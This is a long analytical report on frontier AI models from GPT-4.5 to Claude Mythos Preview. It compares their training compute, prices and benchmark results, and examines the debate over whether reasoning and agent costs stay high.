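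Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported on the day of release that the model already lagged behind its competitors. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the first version of its safety report that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it performed below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI deleted the quoted statement within hours, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. METR, which had access to an earlier version for a week, also placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, with a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 30 minutes.

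GPT-4.5 never held the record on the ECI. When it came out, o1 was 5 points ahead, or about four months of frontier progress, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, was 4 points ahead. GPT-4.5 led only among non-reasoning models, where it beat the previous leader, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash, by less than 2 points.

For non-reasoning models, Epoch AI finds a trend of 6 points a year. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4 had almost two years earlier, close to the 11.7 that the trend predicts. The match is partly a result of the method, because those two models are the first and last in the series that Epoch used. Still, the scores show no sign of a capability jump, even though OpenAI had a much larger compute budget and two years of improvements in training methods.

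Coding was probably GPT-4.5's most commercially damaging weakness. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", the common nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though he was inferring OpenAI's view from outside the company. GPT-4.5 is 3 points ahead of that model on the ECI, but the index averages over many skills, so GPT-4.5 could still be worse at coding, the skill customers were paying for.

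### Where size did help

A larger pretraining run mostly added factual knowledge. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, so it declined almost none. It made up fewer facts than GPT-4o because it could answer more questions correctly, and it was hardly more likely to decline when it couldn't. o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, declining about one question in eleven. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 78%, against 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o, but it invented answers 19% of the time, only slightly less than o1's 20%.

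Reasoning training improved mathematics more than factual recall. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If so, comparing the two gives a rough measure of what reasoning training adds to a model. GPT-4o scored 13% on AIME and o1 scored 74%, while SimpleQA scores rose only from 38% to 47%. The smaller and cheaper o3-mini had the best mathematics score in the table and the worst factual recall. GPT-4.5's size was a good sign for a buyer who needed an accurate answer about an obscure person without a search engine, but it would have badly misled a buyer with a mathematics problem.

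Some of the gains are harder to measure. In three comparisons that OpenAI ran itself, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of prompts. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, reports huge improvements on SimpleQA but describes the gains elsewhere as hard to see. It notes that fewer hallucinations and better emotional intelligence are difficult to judge by trying the model out.

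### How GPT-5 did better with less

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it set an ECI record of 150.0, more than 12 points above GPT-4.5. It beat the previous leader, o3-pro, by 2.5 points, close to the 2.2 the trend predicted, so it was not a jump either. Its list price was far below GPT-4.5's. OpenAI made it the default model for everyone logged in to ChatGPT, including free users, whereas GPT-4.5 had started with subscribers paying $200 a month.

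Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI shifting its effort to post-training, which follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards the model for good answers. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September of that year, the methods behind reasoning models let developers triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as they would from tripling pretraining compute.

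Epoch illustrates the trade-off between pretraining and post-training with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The incentive to keep scaling post-training is just as strong, because tripling it costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for tripling the original pretraining.

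These figures are illustrative. The $200 million is about half of what Epoch's estimate of the training run implies, and Epoch warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. In the scores above, on competition mathematics reasoning training replaced a great deal of pretraining, but on factual recall it replaced very little.

Scaling up post-training was also only temporarily cheaper than scaling up pretraining. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training spending becomes $200 million in eight months, and tripling it then costs as much as tripling the pretraining. This is why Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute again.

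Although post-training was cheap, Epoch thinks it would have taken OpenAI too long to apply it to GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and carefully designed practice tasks, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI was losing to Anthropic on coding and the public had expected a "GPT-5" since 2023, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch doubts that this was decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

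A limited supply of chips was probably another reason for GPT-5's smaller training run. On the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You told the publication Transformer that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. On this account, the larger run was nearly impossible. Epoch's explanation, that the smaller run was a good investment, probably applied too. Neither explanation implies that a larger GPT-5 would have been a worse model.

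### Research spending still rose

Although GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and projected to reach $9 billion in 2025. This covers experiments, trial runs and unreleased models as well as final training runs. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5.

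On the middle estimate of $390 million, GPT-4.5's final run accounted for about 8% of the 2024 total. Both yearly totals are uncertain. The 2024 figure comes from documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and it depends on how Epoch AI spread the cost of research computers over time. The 2025 figure is a projection reported by The Information. Even so, the final run was clearly a small part of the spending. An outsider tracking only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back in 2025, when its research budget nearly doubled.

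Distillation would further complicate the comparison. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on GPT-4.5's outputs, which it has not said, part of GPT-4.5's training compute should arguably count toward GPT-5's total as well.

### Other large runs, and an untested combination

OpenAI wasn't the only developer whose largest training run didn't produce the best model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI notes that it didn't clearly outperform rival companies' best models. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while compute for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. In a milder example, Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the ECI in July 2025 despite its $500 million training run, slightly below o3-pro and 3 points below GPT-5, which came out a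 month later.

None of this shows that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning and competed against models that had it, so its defenders can reasonably say that its results reflected this lack more than the value of size. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a stronger foundation for future reasoning models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay by tmychow, supports this with evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so outsiders couldn't compare one with GPT-5.

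GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison because it isn't a reasoning model either. It came out within seven weeks of GPT-4.5 and scored only a tenth of a point lower on the ECI, at $2/$8. GPT-4.5 cost 38 times as much for input and 19 times as much for output. GPT-4.1 mini, at $0.40/$1.60, was less than 2 points behind.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, 46 days after GPT-4.5, and told developers the same day that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. It said that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency". The claim is fair but somewhat generous to GPT-4.1, since GPT-4.5 still scored higher on GPQA, SWE-Lancer and several tests of instruction following. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 by 26.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the scores in the same announcement differ by 16.6.

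A spokesperson gave TechCrunch another reason, in a report carried by Ammon News, saying that OpenAI was withdrawing the model "to prioritize building future models". OpenAI had described the same trade-off at launch, and it concerns chips more than money. Even if $150 per million tokens covered the cost of running GPT-4.5, every chip serving it was unavailable for training the next model or for serving a cheaper one to many more people.

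The high price may have made the problem worse. Few developers will pay 19 times as much for a similar score, and a model with little traffic can't fill its batches, so each remaining request costs more to serve. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's API usage, but it cited limited usage in its *Model Release Notes* when it announced in May 2026 that it would also retire the model from ChatGPT. By then only paying subscribers could select it, through a settings menu.

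Some users wanted to keep GPT-4.5. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, one user insisted that GPT-5 could not replace it for writing. Developers lost access to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called its most knowledgeable model, because too few of them needed that knowledge enough to justify the chips it used. Safety was not the reason, as OpenAI's tests before release had found no significant increase in risk over existing models.

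## o1 and o3, which spent more computing on each answer

The reasoning models that beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics came from a change in post-training. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in September 2024. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a competition question with a known numerical answer or a coding task with tests. The model writes out attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that this training taught o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one wasn't working. *o1 a technical primer*, an Alignment Forum essay, explains that o1 searches for a solution by writing, without a separate search program.

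OpenAI published these scores at launch, and it got them by running o1 with the maximum amount of computing per answer. Customers could use only o1-preview at first. Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and MMLU is a broad exam of academic knowledge.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
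| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, percentile among humans | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest in mathematics and programming and small on MMLU. Human testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. As the second row shows, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only 4 points, at about 64 times the cost. A single o1 attempt scored 65 points higher than a single GPT-4o attempt. With 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

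As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, none of this required a larger model. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, in which case the two have the same number of parameters. In *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), Toby Ord guesses that the first reasoning models took about 1% more training compute than the models they were built on. An outsider tracking only model size or training compute would therefore have missed o1.

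OpenAI's list price rose to $15/$60 per million input/output tokens for o1-preview, six times GPT-4o's $2.50/$10, and users also paid for the hidden reasoning tokens. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o cost half a cent. If o1-preview wrote 5,000 tokens to reach the same answer, it cost 30 cents, or 60 times as much. Long reasoning fills the key-value cache, which makes each token somewhat more expensive to serve, but OpenAI was also the only company selling such a model, so it could charge a high margin.

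On the ECI, o1-preview scored 135.9, against 130.0 for the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so like o1-mini it was a capability jump.

### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024 OpenAI let the nonprofit ARC Prize test a preview of o1's successor, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Larger models had made very little progress on it, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and o1's results were modest.

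ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the o3 preview's results at two settings on the same 100 unpublished tasks. With 6 attempts per task, it scored 75.7% at about $26 per task. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

The expensive run made about 170 times as many attempts as the cheaper one, but the model reasoned for about the same length in each. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens and the expensive run used 5.7 billion, or about 56,000 per attempt in both cases. The extra attempts solved about 12 more tasks, at roughly $38,000 for each additional task.

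The dollar figures are weaker evidence than the token counts because OpenAI had not yet priced o3, so ARC Prize had to assume a price. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that in spring 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another model, o1-pro, which raised the estimate for the expensive setting from around $3,000 per task to possibly $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560 per task for the same run.

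Two things make the score a little less impressive. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. A large ensemble of low-compute, purpose-built programs from ARC Prize's own competition could also score 81% on a similar private set. But the preview also did well on other tests. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that it scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had reached 10%. ARC Prize concluded that nobody could have got the ARC-AGI-1 result by spending more compute on GPT-4, which fits what OpenAI found when it gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at AIME.

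The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, tuned for chat, and customers couldn't buy as much computing per answer as the preview had used. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for ARC Prize to include the result on its leaderboard. It got 82% of those right, but that probably overstates its accuracy, since the easier tasks tended to come back first. The released product fell short of what the December headline would have led customers to expect.

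### The same scores for fifty cents

In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.52 per task, about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
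| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

Comparing the two scores of about 75% is a fairer way to measure the fall in cost per task than dividing $4,560 by $0.52. That division gives a fall of almost 9,000-fold in little more than a year, mostly because the 1,024 attempts were such poor value for money. The Gemini 3 Pro figures, which come from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), imply a 53-fold fall in eleven months. The comment lists the o3 preview at $200 per task, probably from the older assumed price. With that figure, the fall would be 400-fold.

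Some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and developers had a strong incentive to practise on its public tasks. The harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a partial check. The released o3 scored 2.9% on it at medium effort, for $2.52 per task. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% for $0.96 per task. Its predecessor, at the same list price, had scored 31.1%. ARC-AGI-2 still consists of grid puzzles, though, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* mentions the objection that techniques tuned to them may not help with real work.

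In December 2024, an outsider could have learned from the preview's score that the ability existed, and from its enormous cost how far it was from practical use. ARC Prize wrote at the time that the cost would probably fall dramatically within months or years and that people should plan for it. A high cost is informative in this way only when the spending produces a good result. The released o3 failed 97% of ARC-AGI-2 at $2.52 per task, and nobody could have inferred from that cost that a cheaper model would soon pass most of the benchmark.

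### Whether reasoning stays expensive

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the cost of reasoning is a lasting problem, because a developer pays for training once but somebody pays for the reasoning tokens every time the model is used. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he tries to measure how much of reasoning models' improvement comes from those tokens. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was the model Anthropic started from. He plots the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it uses and reads off the score it would get with as few tokens as the older model. He attributes any gain at that point to better training and the rest to longer reasoning.

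| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Two of Epoch's researchers had attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. They credited training with everything the reasoning model gained with its thinking switched off. Even then, they noted, its visible reasoning was about twice as long as the older model's, which made their split uncertain. Ord's comparison at equal token counts accounts for that extra length.

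Ord's split is a good account of what users pay for but a worse one of where the ability came from, since, as he says himself, training made the extra tokens useful.

Ord also argues that more reinforcement learning can't replace the extra tokens. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 show its AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computing per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. He concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in computing per answer takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Extrapolating o1's training trend gives roughly 4,000-fold, but o3's results are closer to his estimate, with its score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

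Such increases were practical only while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. By the time xAI trained Grok 4, reinforcement learning apparently used as much compute as pretraining, so another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord expects developers to rely on longer reasoning from then on, which makes each answer cost more.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts and that each line is based on only a handful of points. It also cites a study in which one reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of another. In Ord's comparison, doubling the slope would make training compute as productive as inference compute. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't refute Ord, but it shows that his ratio isn't constant.

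Epoch mainly disputes that the costs will stay high. It thinks the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, because developers train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and get better chips. In Epoch's example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini about 43 million output tokens at high effort in April 2025, and took GPT-5.2 about 5 million at low effort in December. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, at $14 per million according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, so Epoch puts the saving at roughly threefold over eight months. That works out at about fivefold a year, the bottom of its range. The cost of the ARC-AGI-1 scores fell much faster, but that and the FrontierMath comparison are each a single example.

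Epoch cautions that models may have a minimum size below which distillation can't make them good at general work. It also notes that distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the measured decline may be steeper than the real one.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

Ord's other evidence concerns agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially* (2025) uses a METR chart showing how long a task each model could complete for a given amount of money. Ord divides the cost by the time a human engineer would need, which gives an hourly rate to compare with the engineer's $120.

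Each model cost less than the engineer at its most economical task length, ranging from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the longer tasks cost about 25 times as much in total, though they were less than three times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, or $525 for an attempt that fails half the time. The engineer would charge $180 for the same task.

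Ord infers that the longest tasks AI can complete are becoming impractically expensive, and that real use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. He calls the evidence moderate, which seems about right. METR apparently based its price estimates for OpenAI's models on o1's price, and Ord suspects the estimates are several times too high. If the true cost was a fifth of the estimate, o3 at its limit cost $70 an hour, well below the engineer's rate. He also didn't plot cost against release date. Two of the models on his chart, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out a year apart and have the same lowest hourly rate, which doesn't fit a steady rise in costs.

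Ord and Epoch disagree largely because Ord prices the newest ability at launch, while Epoch prices the same ability a year or two later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) supports both views. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. If an agent first costs ten times too much to be worth using, Epoch's rates imply that it would become worth using in 12 to 17 months. Starting from o3's $350 an hour, the price would take six to eight months to fall to the engineer's.

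Epoch therefore has the better case on whether any particular cost persists. Ord may still be right that the wait for prices to fall gets longer with each generation, if launch costs rise faster than the cost of old abilities falls, but a chart with a few models and doubtful prices is too little evidence to tell. A company with routine work to automate can wait for the price to fall, but someone who wants to use a new ability before anyone else, for good or ill, has to pay the launch price.

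### One model, many scores

A reasoning model's score depends on how much the user spends on each answer, so its size or list price can't indicate a single level of capability. Developers now offer an effort setting that lets users choose how much to spend, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a model as a line of connected points, one for each level of reasoning, with cost on the horizontal axis. The lines usually flatten as the model thinks for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that charts like this make the returns look better than they are, because each step along the cost axis multiplies the cost. A straight line on such a chart means that cost rises exponentially with the score.

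The benefit of extra effort depends on the task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort. On ARC-AGI-2, going from high to maximum effort raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%. Which model is more capable can also depend on the token budget. Ord notes that in another METR chart, o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 when all three can use only a few tokens, even though both newer models are far ahead with a large budget.

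Scores on long tasks depend on spending and also on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the task and controls what the model can still see of its earlier work. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games with no instructions, which can take many steps. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

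GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, at a lower cost, when the harness preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% for $19,000 with that harness and 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard one, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Preserving the reasoning presumably helped because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

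## Claude Mythos Preview, priced at five times Claude Opus

GPT-4.5 was very expensive but still trailed cheaper models. A year later, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview provided the best recent evidence that large, expensive models are more capable. Outsiders learned about its size and cost before they saw any scores.

In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 internal files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos API & Pricing* (2026), a vendor blog post based on the Fortune report, quotes the draft. The draft described a new tier named Capybara as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". It described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and very expensive for customers too, but gave no price. Anthropic blamed human error for the exposure, called the files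 early drafts, and said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations got the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists the price as $25/$125. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released two months earlier at $5/$25, but only two-thirds more than the older Opus 4.1, which had cost $15/$75.

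### What Anthropic said about size, and what outsiders inferred

The word "larger" in the leaked draft is almost all Anthropic is known to have written about the model's size. It could refer to total parameters, active parameters or both, and the draft didn't specify how much larger the model was. Anthropic launched the model as its most capable yet for coding and agentic tasks but gave no parameter count. It also kept the size and architecture of the June successors secret, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article.

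Outsiders have suggested that Mythos has about 10 trillion total parameters. A comment under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* reasons from the chips that Anthropic probably designed each model for. Opus 4 probably targeted an Amazon system with 6 terabytes of memory per rack, so it might have 3 trillion parameters, which would fill half the rack at one byte each. The hardware hardly constrains the estimate for Mythos, which plausibly targeted Google's TPUv7. Those chips come in pods of up to 9,216, with 192 gigabytes per chip, and a full pod could hold 10 trillion parameters more than 170 times over. The commenter chose 10 trillion as a plausible step up from Opus.

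*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, another forum post, cites much better scores on tests of memorised facts such as SimpleQA and attributes them to "a new big base model". That inference is reasonable, since GPT-4.5 had its clearest advantage on SimpleQA, but it doesn't indicate how big the model is.

Training compute is just as uncertain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong essay on Mythos Preview, discusses both speculation that Anthropic scaled up pretraining and a figure of 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure would roughly match the industry's long-term trend, though it could still be a large increase for Anthropic. There is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview is larger than Opus, but little evidence for any particular size.

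### Whether the price reflected cost

Some observers doubted that $25/$125 per million input/output tokens was a real price. Anthropic had committed $100 million in usage credits, enough for 4 trillion input tokens at that rate, so many participants weren't spending their own money. The price may have been meant mainly to stop them from wasting scarce tokens.

More likely, the price roughly followed Anthropic's costs. The draft had described the model as very expensive to serve before anyone outside the company knew the price. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered the model through their clouds, and if it had sold far below cost, someone would have lost money on every token. Anthropic could also have added a large margin, since chips were scarce and the model had no equal competitor at launch. On this view, the price was bound to look too high by late 2026, once better chip systems and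 a rival model from OpenAI arrived. Anthropic charged much less for the successors: $10/$50 in June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and $8/$40 for the version described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Even if a model's price reflects its cost, the price is weak evidence of total parameters when the developer serves the model on a large enough system of linked chips. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model stores 10 trillion parameters at one byte each and uses 300 billion of them per token. On chips like the H100, the arithmetic for each token takes 0.6 milliseconds of one chip's time. The system also has to read 10 terabytes of parameters at each step, but all the requests in the batch share that read. Each token's share takes about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 requests, five times as long as the arithmetic, but only 0.03 milliseconds with 100,000 requests, which adds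 little to the cost.

Only a very large system can handle such a batch, because the system must store a key-value cache for every request. Even with a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, 100,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would take up about 700 terabytes. A full TPUv7 pod can hold that, but a 6-terabyte rack can't. On the pod, the cost of a token depends mainly on the active parameters and the cache. On smaller systems, a model of this size might cost twice as much to serve, but not ten times as much. Mythos Preview's fivefold price is therefore better evidence of more computation per token than of five times as many parameters.

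### How much better it was than Opus 4.6

The gains over Opus 4.6 ranged from very small to large. Most of the scores below come from the system card, the capabilities and safety report that Anthropic published with the model. The last row is from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
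|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Speeding up code that trains a language model | 34× | 52× |
| Rediscovering insights from unpublished machine-learning research | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

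In one of Anthropic's tests, changing the software around Opus 4.6 improved the result more than switching to its larger successor, Mythos Preview. With the standard software, Opus 4.6 made a piece of chip code run 190 times as fast, and Mythos Preview made it run 399 times as fast. With experimental software, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times.

To compare the model with the trend, Anthropic made its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one line to its record-setting models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

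The ratio varies so much because the second line is fitted to very few models. With the break at Opus 4.5, the AECI rises by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after. With the break at Opus 4.6, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the second line covers just 61 days. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the second slope would have been about half as steep.

Measuring how far Mythos Preview lies above the old line avoids most of this problem. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses the system card for Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic fits a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, is only 1 point above it.

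The strongest evidence that the new tier mattered is that, within nine days, Anthropic released both Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's trend, and a model in its established tier that was roughly on trend. After further work on the cheaper line, Anthropic (2026) reported in late May that Opus 4.8 still did not advance beyond Mythos Preview.

Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers. It gave external reviewers more detail but did not publish the advances, so the public can't tell how much those advances had to do with training a larger model. If they had applied equally to every tier, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless they came too late for it.

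Anthropic also warned that the error bars on Mythos Preview's score were quite large. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so only a few could determine the score, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have made the jump look larger or smaller.

### METR's 16 hours and the dispute over the ECI

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The existing trend predicts a gain of that size. If this task length doubles every three months, 12 hours becomes 19 after two months, and if it doubles every 4.2 months, 12 becomes 17. METR's interval runs from below the Opus 4.6 estimate to more than four times it, so the result is compatible with both no progress and a very large jump.

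METR can't narrow this down much with its present tasks and calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most reasonable changes to the statistical model lower the 50% estimates for recent AI models and often raise the 80% ones. At 80% reliability, including Mythos Preview hardly changes the doubling time, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's results as 4.2 months without it and 4 months with it.

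Predictions made before METR's result varied widely. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours from the model's general capability scores. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the AECI gain into 87 hours. In the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter discussed a 5.7-fold gain derived from a coding benchmark, which would imply about 68 hours. Another replied that a step change in model size and pretraining compute should be off trend. The two higher predictions are above METR's interval, but its test had too few long tasks to firmly rule them out.

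In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people were overreacting to METR's graph. He objects that the graph covers only software and requires only a 50% success rate, and adds that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the broader ECI. He accepts that Mythos was very good at coding compared with its predecessors, but guessed that it would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. That guess looks sound, since Anthropic later reported 17.9% for a successor, Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.2 then reached 41.3%.

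Marcus's claim about the ECI depends on a graph by Ramez Naam, a writer on technology. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that Epoch AI had not released an official score for Mythos Preview. According to a reader's comment under the essay, Naam converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale. His graph, which shows Mythos Preview near the trend, thus uses the same data as the graph that shows it well above the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Naam used a Claude Opus model for the conversion and that most older models' scores match their public values, but at least one doesn't.

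Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different trends. Anthropic compared the model with earlier Claude models, while Naam's conversion also allows a comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. Opus 4.6 never led the public ECI, so a large improvement over it is a smaller improvement over the leading models.

Public scores for neighbouring models give a rough idea of how far Mythos Preview was from the industry trend. GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scores 158.6 on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, the industry trend reaches about 159.8 on 7 April. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos Preview's successor, scored 162.5 in June. Even if Mythos Preview had already been that good, it would have been less than 3 points above the trend, which is within the index's uncertainty. Marcus and Anthropic are probably both right, Marcus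 about the industry's general capabilities and Anthropic about its own models.

### The simulated network attack

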